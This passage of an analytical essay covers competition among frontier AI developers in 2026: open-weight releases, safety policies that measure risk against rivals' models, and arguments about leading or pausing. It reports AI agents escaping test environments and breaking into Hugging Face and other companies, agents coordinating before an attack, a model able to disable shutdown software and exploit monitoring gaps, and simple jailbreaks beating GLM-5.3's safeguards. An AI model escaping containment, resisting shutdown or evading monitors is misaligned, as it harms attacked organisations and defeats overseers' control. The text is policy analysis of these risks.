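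These tests also compare open with closed models at least as much as they compare followers with leaders. Whether it leads or follows, a developer can filter and monitor requests if it keeps its weights private, as Anthropic does, and loses those protections if it publishes the weights, as Z.ai did. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a December comparison of how models behave when they work independently. Still, a company that chooses to publish the weights of a model that can attack computer networks is responsible for the safeguards it gives up.

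### Careful followers and careless leaders

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but at first gave access only to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai held back the weights because of the risk of cyberattacks. The reporters Baptista and Chen add that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

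This was close to what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview four months earlier. Followers can copy a leader's precautions as well as its abilities, and B could have done the same. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights within weeks, while Anthropic kept control of its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) then reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

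DeepSeek's latest model also has stronger controls than its earlier ones, according to a Chinese safety group cited in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

The leaders, which have the best grades, also have weaknesses in who can block a profitable but dangerous release. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its executives' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. One expert noted that Anthropic had no independent audit.

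Anthropic's history fits neither stereotype. In 2022 it held back a chatbot and lost its place in the market, so when it released Claude the following year, it was a follower that had taken more care than the leader. In 2023, still behind OpenAI, it adopted a strict policy on when it would stop development. By June 2026, when its models were ahead in hacking ability, it had weakened that policy. This history shows that a company's values and circumstances can matter more than its position, though one company's example can't show that leading makes companies less careful.

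### When leading companies lost control

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could attack software. Some of them escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents used OpenAI's latest flagship models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (Wei, 2026, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before the attack, and that Anthropic's agents had got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Members of Congress have called for an urgent effort to find out what went wrong and keep it from happening again.

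The News International's *Chinese AI model’s role in OpenAI probe raises concerns over US guardrails* (2026) reports that a Chinese model helped to identify and stop the OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face attack. It warns that strict safeguards on American models can obstruct legitimate security work and push defenders towards open models such as GLM-5.2. Wei concludes that closed models are not inherently safer. This is right about a loss of control inside a company but less convincing about misuse, since criminals can download GLM-5.2 as well as defenders.

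None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they undermine the assumption that a leader's system is dangerous mainly because others will copy it. In the original example, A controls its system carefully and B is the weak point. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped even though both companies had more safety staff and better grades than almost any follower.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents also became public after the evidence deadline for the Future of Life Institute's index, so the two companies' grades don't account for them.

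### Why an honest company can look worse

A company may have more known incidents than its rivals because it looks harder for them and publishes what it finds, so the longest list doesn't necessarily belong to the most careless company. Suppose companies A and B each have ten incidents in a year. A searches its records and publishes a report on the eight it finds, while B hardly looks, finds one and says nothing, so the public knows of eight incidents at A and none at B. The next year A has only nine incidents, but its monitoring has improved and it finds and publishes all nine, so its public record looks worse even though it has become safer.

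According to ChinaTechNews, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents involving their own agents, whereas independent researchers revealed a similar escape by Moonshot's Kimi K3. A company can't always keep an agent's break-in quiet, because the victim may notice it, but it can easily stay silent about a failure that affects only its own computers.

Companies that disclose their ordinary safety practices can also draw criticism that less open companies avoid. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute advised it to assess the risks earlier. Companies that said nothing about this received no such advice, though some of them may have done no outside testing.

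Outsiders have also scrutinized American companies more closely than Chinese ones. A former State Department official writing in Just Security notes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from UK AISI, which has existed since 2023. American testers examined DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stalled inside the government.

Disclosure therefore distorts the evidence in two directions. It raises the leaders' grades in the index, which gives credit for publishing documents, but it also adds to their list of known incidents. Tests that outsiders run the same way on every model avoid both problems, but they mostly measure resistance to misuse. Nobody has published a similar comparison of how well companies contain their own systems.

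Still, some of the difference in known incidents is probably real, because breaking out of a test environment takes skill and the leaders have the most capable systems. On the simulated attack that UK AISI / CAISI used, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. More capable systems need stronger containment, so a leader can take more care than its followers and still be more likely to lose control.

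### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies also look at one another when deciding how much care to take. Most frontier developers have published safety policies, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability requires. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found 13 such policies in October 2025. In at least six, the developers explicitly or implicitly measured risk against what competitors' models already made possible.

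This is a particular use of marginal risk. If a rival has already released an equally capable system with weaker safeguards, the company may decide that relaxing its own would add little danger. The three leading companies' policies in force at the time differed in when they allowed this:

- OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had a system with a High or Critical ability and no comparable safeguards. It had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence that it was doing so.
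- Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds without equivalent measures, or was about to. It would then acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the American government to act.
- Google DeepMind could relax the security around its weights if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

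Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had allowed much narrower exceptions. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's experts looked at more recent versions of the companies' safety policies. They found that OpenAI's policy still allowed it to adjust its requirements according to what competitors did. They also concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively abandoned the promises to pause in earlier versions of its policy, and that Meta had retreated from its own.

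Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such clauses reliably. First, a company has to establish that the rival's system is as capable, although companies struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own systems. Then it has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although many safeguards are secret. Finally, it has to judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk. A company that wants to save time or money has a reason to decide each question in favor of lowering its safeguards.

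The last judgement is the hardest to justify. For misuse, it holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both together. An amateur may know only the most famous chatbot, so weakening its safeguards could help him even if a more dangerous model already exists. For loss of control, the argument mostly fails because each additional system brings its own chance of escape.

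### What Anthropic's new policy removed

In earlier versions of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models approached a danger threshold, whether or not competitors also paused. The Future of Life Institute's experts judged that version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted between October 2025 and June 2026, replaced this promise with a pause that the company would consider depending on its competitors. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

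The earlier marginal-risk clause let Anthropic lower particular safeguards when a rival was already creating the same danger. Version 3.0 goes further by making rivals relevant to whether Anthropic should stop at all.

Any duty to delay therefore now depends partly on Anthropic's position. If Anthropic is well ahead, a pause would hold back the frontier, and the company can't easily argue that others would reach the same danger at once. Anthropic can make that argument if OpenAI is only two weeks behind. The condition restrains a company most when it has a long lead, and few companies had one in the autumn of 2026.

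Supporters can say that the old promise had become unrealistic. A careful company that stops alone might lose its influence without making anyone safer, and a promise that nobody expects a company to keep has little value. But a promise made in advance is meant to bind the company when keeping it would hurt the business. If competition was always going to be a good enough reason to continue, the original promise gave people little to rely on.

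One of the experts thought Anthropic's retreat had weakened safety frameworks everywhere. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for some kind of joint pause. But the institute notes that each would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms, and that none has offered to pause first.

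### How three companies can lower one another's standards

Suppose companies A, B and C have equally capable systems, with safeguards that block 95%, 90% and 80% of misuse attempts respectively. Under its own policy, each company may weaken its safeguards to match a less careful rival's, and a cut of two percentage points counts as too small to matter.

The last two columns give an attacker's chance of success with one attempt at C, and with one attempt at each of the three companies.

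| What happens | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Attacker tries only C | Attacker tries all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting point | 95% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| B matches C | 95% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 39% |
| A matches them both | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 49% |
| C cuts by two points and the others match it | 78% | 78% | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| The same thing happens four more times | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 66% |

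If every attacker already knew to use C and tried nobody else, A and B could lower their safeguards to 80% without adding any risk. This is the situation in which marginal-risk clauses make most sense. But an attacker who tries all three companies now has a 49% chance of success instead of 32%. (This assumes that an attempt's success at one company doesn't affect its chances at another. The increase would be smaller if the same tricks tended to work on all three.)

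In the later rounds, the risk rises even for attackers who use only C. Every cut looks small compared with the latest standard, and nobody compares the result with the companies' original standards. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a "race to the bottom", in which a single careless company leads the others to drop their standards quickly, as B and A do at the start of this example.

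OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival would help only a little. A and B would have to stop at 81% instead of 80%, and could then follow C down as long as they stayed one point above it. A fixed minimum that applied regardless of what competitors did would stop the decline.

C starts both rounds of decline, so it may deserve the most blame, but its carelessness doesn't fully excuse the others. A had already shown that a company could block 95% of attempts, and it chose to stop.

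### Why the leader has nobody to point to

A company can invoke a marginal-risk clause only if a rival has a comparable system. When A's system first becomes able to attack power grids in January, no other system can, so the marginal risk of releasing it is the full risk, and A has no more advanced rival with weaker safeguards to point to. B can point to A in July, but only if A's safeguards are weak, so strong safeguards at A also prevent B from using the clause to justify weak ones.

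In the original example, A has no comparable rival for six months. Once B starts selling its unguarded system, a marginal-risk clause could let A lower its safeguards too. Anthropic's 2025 clause could have let A do so sooner, because it also covered rivals that were about to cross the threshold. If B is clearly going to finish in July, A might start relaxing its safeguards in June.

When a lead is short, the leader soon has a rival at its level to point to as an excuse. Google's lead of about two weeks in the autumn of 2026 would have given it very little time as the only company at that level. A company that leads overall but trails in a particular dangerous ability could also point to the rival ahead of it in that ability.

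A leader might still argue that someone else would soon have built the same thing. This replaceability argument depends on a prediction, whereas a marginal-risk clause is supposed to depend on a system that already exists or nearly does.

### A poor excuse or a useful test?

Critics of marginal risk object that other people's recklessness doesn't normally make it acceptable to endanger lives. Dividing the risk among companies doesn't make it small either. There are only three to ten frontier developers, so one company's share might be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is an intolerable chance of killing millions of people, a tenth of it is probably intolerable too. The method also rewards companies for moving in small steps, and companies that use it take their rivals' conduct as given when they could be trying to agree on something better.

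One reply is that a single company's contribution can be much smaller than a tenth. Suppose three companies each have a 90% chance of building an extremely powerful system, and the first such system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, after which the others no longer matter. The total risk is 49.95%. If one company drops out, the risk only falls to 49.5%, but if all three drop out, it falls to zero. The small effect of one company leaving is therefore a good reason for the companies to make an agreement, but it does little to show that any of them is behaving acceptably.

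One argument for measuring marginal risk is that it can show which precautions are worth paying for. If anyone can download a model that explains a particular attack, a company that spends millions to stop its own chatbot from explaining it may protect nobody. It could spend the money on containing its agents instead. Williams and colleagues accept that measuring marginal risk is often sensible, but their main concern is the use of a competitor's model as the baseline.

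This defence supports only a limited kind of clause. Under it, a company could drop a specific safeguard once outside testers had confirmed that it no longer protected anyone, but the company's limit on the total risk from its own systems would not change. Such a clause would not have allowed A to fall from 95% to 80% just because C was careless, since A's safeguards were still stopping some attackers.

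The law may not accept the broader excuse either. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to kill him. Each owner can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. A company that recognised a danger, guarded against it and then weakened its safeguards because a rival had none would find it especially hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

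Other industries also compare risks, but usually to stop standards from falling. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

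## The strategic case for staying in front, and its critics

A frontier leader cannot excuse its work by pointing to a more advanced rival, but it can argue that the world is safer with a careful company in front. If that is true, leading could lower the total risk even though it speeds up followers. Anthropic has made this argument more fully than any other company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts safety practices so that competitors feel pressure to match them.

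Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that staying in front means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also admits "a real tension" in the strategy. It works better for the company that leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that leading accelerates the field but disagree about whether the benefits outweigh that effect.

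Supporters of leading claim that a careful leader can improve its rivals' practices, study the newest systems, gain a say in policy, and use up its lead by pausing capability work to focus on safety.

### Improving rivals' practices

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

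Zvi Mowshowitz likes this idea but sees a weakness. People who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, and that its rivals copy that too.

Some evidence suggests that the influence is real. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Z.ai's early restrictions on GLM-5.3, which resembled Anthropic's on Mythos Preview, may be another example. But a company with this influence can also lower standards, as Anthropic may have done when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

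In the example of companies A and B, the total risk over three years is 10.5 percentage points when both build. B's system accounts for 7.5 of those points, because it exists for 2.5 years and adds 3 points a year. A can therefore offset the risk its lead adds by persuading B to be more careful. How careful B would have to become, and so how much influence A would need, depends on what would have happened if A had not led.

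| If A had not led | Total risk | Risk that A's lead adds | B's yearly risk would have to fall from 3 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would have built nothing, and nobody would have replaced it | 4.5 | 6 | 0.6 |
| A would have followed B by six months | 5.5 | 5 | 1 |
| An equally careful company would have led three months later | 9.5 | 1 | 2.6 |

In the second row, B finishes after 18 months and adds 4.5 points, and A finishes after two years and adds 1. To justify leading instead of following, A would have to make B as careful as A is. If A would have had some influence as a follower, leading would have to achieve even more.

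In the third row, B needs to become only 13% safer, so the argument is much easier to make if a similar company would soon have taken the lead anyway, as often seemed likely in the autumn of 2026. But when rivals are that close, the leader also has less time to use its position for anything else.

It is also unclear how much of this influence requires being first. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, while it was behind OpenAI, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully.

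Others at Anthropic have put the point more strongly. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, published a list of criticisms that included the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply, in which he seemed to accept that the comment could have been handled better but maintained that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. But a company can be at the frontier without being alone in front. One that trails by three weeks can probably attract the same recruits and customers as one that leads by three weeks, and it does less to show rivals what is possible.

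### Studying the newest systems

Much safety research concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying alignment in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers had little to learn from slowing down. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for learning how AI systems go wrong.

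If he is right, safety researchers need access to advanced systems, but they may not need it before anyone else. A company a month behind can run the same experiments a month later. Outsiders can also study a system they did not build. Anthropic now gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so a researcher can examine its newest models without working for a company that races.

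Going first matters most if the leader finds a danger in time to warn others. Suppose A discovers in February that its training method produces systems that hide their mistakes. If A publishes the finding, B can change its own training before finishing in July. The warning would outweigh the acceleration effect only if it prevented more harm than B's earlier arrival causes. This could happen if B would otherwise have used the same method and acts on the warning.

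### A voice in policy

Lawmakers have good reason to listen to the company that builds the most capable systems, because it knows things they don't. CA23 calls commercial success "extremely useful for policy influence". Companies with the best model are often commercially successful, though success does not require having the best model.

In the example, a law that made B match A's safeguards would save 2 points a year. To offset the 3-point acceleration effect, it would have to be in force for 18 months of the three-year period, which means taking effect within 18 months of A finishing. It would also have to be a law that legislators would not have passed without A's lead.

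Anthropic can point to policy achievements. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also notes that a White House agreement with AI companies recommended steps similar to Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's lobbying has also worried safety advocates. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal AI safety bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Calvin accepted that the bill contained good provisions, but objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

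Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply of Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft put ideas Anthropic had supported for months into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A leader's influence is therefore a benefit only when the company asks for stricter rules than it would otherwise face, and outsiders can check that only if they see what it asks for.

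### Time to burn

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that precautions require money and time, which only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. He argues that if the leading companies paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, which was recruiting software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

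According to CA23's interpretation of the company's behaviour, Anthropic plans to use its lead in three stages. It will race to the most capable AI that it believes it can control, pause and use up its lead on alignment research, and then let AI rapidly improve itself, hoping to use the result to make the world safe. The first stage conflicts with Amodei's description of the race to the top.

The plan's most obvious weakness is how short the lead is likely to be. CA23 estimates that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use up. That fits the autumn of 2026, when Google held first place for about two weeks. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A one-month lead would provide between a twelfth and a twenty-fourth of that time.

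However, the length of the useful lead depends on which companies agree to pause. If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI or Google could pass it within weeks. If all three paused together, they would have until the next developer caught up. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average suggests this would take several months. So the case for using a lead to pause depends on cooperation between the leading companies, and one company's lead over the others adds little to it.

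Racing also uses up time before the pause begins. Suppose A's years at the frontier brought dangerous systems forward by six months and left A with a one-month lead to spend on a pause. To make up for the lost time, A's researchers would have to achieve more in that month than they and everyone else could have achieved in the six. If work on the newest systems is more than six times as productive, A's researchers would achieve more in the month than they alone would have in the six. But hospitals, power companies and governments would still have lost six months.

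A company would also have to recognise when to stop, and then do so. A leader has less reason to pause if it expects a rival to keep going, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Anthropic's current safety policy lets it consider competitors when deciding whether to pause, so the policy gives little assurance that the company would pause.

### From near the frontier to ahead of it

Anthropic did not always defend leading. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it said that it generally did not publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up AI progress. It had begun to release Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models narrowed. These statements show that the company worried about acceleration, but it did not promise there that Claude would never lead.

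Accounts of private conversations go further. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen understood from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only its second-best models and wait for someone else to move first.

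The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". A critic in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post that defended the release, compared this announcement with Moskovitz's account and accused the company of misleading him.

Anthropic's defenders answered that nobody had made a promise. One of them had often heard the company's staff say they wanted to think carefully about releases, but had understood this as a general view about strategy. Others had never heard of a commitment before Claude 3 came out. Some also doubted that Claude 3 had advanced the frontier much. It appeared a year after GPT-4, and on most tests it was only slightly better than GPT-4 or worse than a later version.

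Another defence is that competition can slow progress. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that when several companies have similar models, they split the available investment and no single leader can charge high prices. This could be true if investors have a fixed amount to spend, but they may also spend more when they see a close race. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* finds it unlikely that the release made OpenAI move people from safety to capability work, because the two need different skills. It leaves open whether OpenAI would have used its future computing power and staff differently with a larger lead.

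The surviving evidence shows that people at Anthropic foresaw, years before the company led, that advancing the frontier could make a race worse. It does not establish that Anthropic broke a binding promise. For judging blame, the foresight matters more than the exact words Amodei used with an investor, because a company that has warned people about acceleration can't later say it had no reason to expect it.

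Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026. According to his *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to believe that pushing towards AI that improves itself was desirable. Calvin's list includes some of the results, such as computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

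Amodei replied to Calvin that the deals were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. He listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and blocking a wide range of biology requests. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

### What Amodei proposed in 2026

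In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress much faster since the summer. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

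Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The essay did not propose a pause, and in November Amodei again called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states build the technology first and would delay great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

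By November the company had also slowed its own work. It delayed a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a new model) by six weeks and, as an experiment, adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new model for AI research and development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

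| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week delay at only 2 to 3 days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic's progress has sped up its rivals by even a few months, its voluntary steps have so far offset a small part of that. A law could offset more, which is a reason to judge the company partly by how hard it pushes for one.

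Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate, and resume only if China's government seemed determined to race. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing.

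### How OpenAI and Google justify leading

OpenAI made a similar case for leading before Anthropic existed. In its 2018 charter, the company argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence the technology's effect on society, because advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. In 2023, Sam Altman added that releasing gradually more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to adapt. That argument supports steady releases by some developer, but it doesn't require OpenAI to be ahead.

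Google has argued more from geopolitics. In February 2025, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. This could justify an American or British company staying ahead of a Chinese one, but it doesn't give Google a reason to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI.

Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that the leaders of the AI companies share a defence, claiming they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. At most one company can be right that it is the safest, but the claim has encouraged several of them to compete for first place.

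### "Against SURA"

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended safety-minded people who stay in the race. He opposed three demands that he calls "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness": that AI companies worried about catastrophe stop even if their rivals continue, that worried employees resign whatever their job, and that a worried country ban or heavily restrict AI progress by itself. He complained that these demands come "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

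Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to pause together. But he thinks that a global pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the fallback, Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sums up Plan C like this:

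1. Safety-minded companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander argues that stopping now would ruin this fallback and even make a global pause less likely. If he is right about both, stopping would only do harm. People who want the companies to stop think it would make a pause more likely, and an example with invented numbers shows how much more likely it would have to be. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would leave a 5% risk of catastrophe, while the risk without a pause is 40% if careful companies stay in the race. The overall risk is then 33%. If the careful companies' leaving would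 raise the risk without a pause to 60%, it would also have to raise the chance of a pause to 49% to break even. If the risk without a pause would rise only to 45%, a 30% chance of a pause would be enough.

People who think careful companies make little difference have good reason to want them to stop. So do people who think a leader's public refusal to continue would shock governments into acting.

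### Building dangerous systems at all

Mowshowitz agrees that the fallback matters, and calls this Alexander's best point. He still thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop. In his view, people who resign and explain why do raise awareness, and continuing to build uses up time. He expects reasonable versions of stopping to help even with Plan C, though he isn't certain. He also thinks building such a thing is wrong, whatever good the builder hopes to do.

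Alexander answered his critics with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He wants all countries to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any should disarm while its enemies stay armed.

Ben Pace replies with a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government. A group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace thinks the government should arrest the citizens too.

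The analogies differ in who bears the danger. Ukraine's army fights the people who attacked it, whereas an AI company exposes everyone to the chance that its own system escapes. The war is therefore a poor comparison for loss of control, but a better one for misuse, where a careful company's system might help people defend themselves. Pace's militia, however, intends to seize power, and the careful companies say they don't. Even if A could show that it lowered the total risk, Mowshowitz's objection would remain, because the people A endangers never agreed to take part.

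### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one leading company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. The company would define the pause itself, to suit how its teams already work. Staff would move to alignment and improving products. If other companies did not follow, it would start training again.

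This makes the comparison with surrender much weaker. Irving's pause is more like a ceasefire that ends if the other side keeps firing. A rival that ignored it would gain only as much time as the pause lasted, and would know that the race would then resume.

Alexander's side can reply that a company could instead offer to pause if its rivals do, and lose nothing in the meantime. Irving doubts that such offers are easier to arrange than a unilateral pause. They commit a company to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. A pause that has already begun gives rivals something definite to respond to.

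With a lead of less than a month, Anthropic would probably lose first place if it paused even briefly. How serious that loss is depends on how much good first place does. If a company can influence others, study advanced systems and talk to lawmakers almost as well from just behind, it would lose little from a conditional pause. If it can't, it could lose much of its influence and still fail to persuade anyone.

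### Everyone thinks they are the good one

Buterin objects that Plan C is nearly the same as openly nationalistic plans to win the race. Each begins with the belief that "we are the good guys" and must build powerful AI before the bad guys do. He borrows a principle from Alexander's earlier writing that good people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest argument, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing is the second kind of method, because a company doesn't need to be careful or well-meaning to train a model quickly.

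Alexander replies that he supports fair bargains, which is why a mutual pause is his first choice. He accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on one, but he denies that the better side should then give up.

This reply is reasonable if someone can tell which side is better, and outsiders can check some of the evidence. In the July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute's experts, Anthropic scored higher overall than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which gives some support to its belief that it is the more careful company. But the same experts gave it a D+ for its plans to control very powerful systems, and being the best of a poor group is a weak reason to trust a company with technology that could kill everyone. Buterin's objection is also hard to answer from the outside, because Anthropic's rivals can't be expected to accept its opinion of itself, and if each company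 acts on its own confidence, they all speed up.

### A reason to distrust rivals

Zarkesh gives a more personal version of this objection. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying it doesn't trust others to lead. He worries that this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Altman, because thinking better of them would make its own speed harder to justify. Employees who see themselves as altruists face the same pressure, since it is painful to consider that their work may have made the world worse. Zarkesh says he didn't see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

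He gives Anthropic much credit for its recent sacrifices, but believes it has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, giving Chinese companies models to distil, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself. He also thinks its suspicion of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

Zarkesh's argument doesn't show that Anthropic's distrust of its rivals is mistaken, since a convenient belief can still be true. CA23, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, thinks Anthropic's current models are obviously better aligned than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, though Amodei warned against treating that as one company's failure, because Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. But the argument is a reason to let outsiders judge whether the distrust is justified, because Anthropic has so much to lose from finding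 that it isn't.

Zarkesh suggests that companies start by using perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text, to set a common pace. OpenAI recently published its models' losses, which are among the industry's most closely guarded figures. He calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. He grants that a rule based on these figures might also suit OpenAI commercially, and that they are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

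### Does a good reason for leading remove responsibility?

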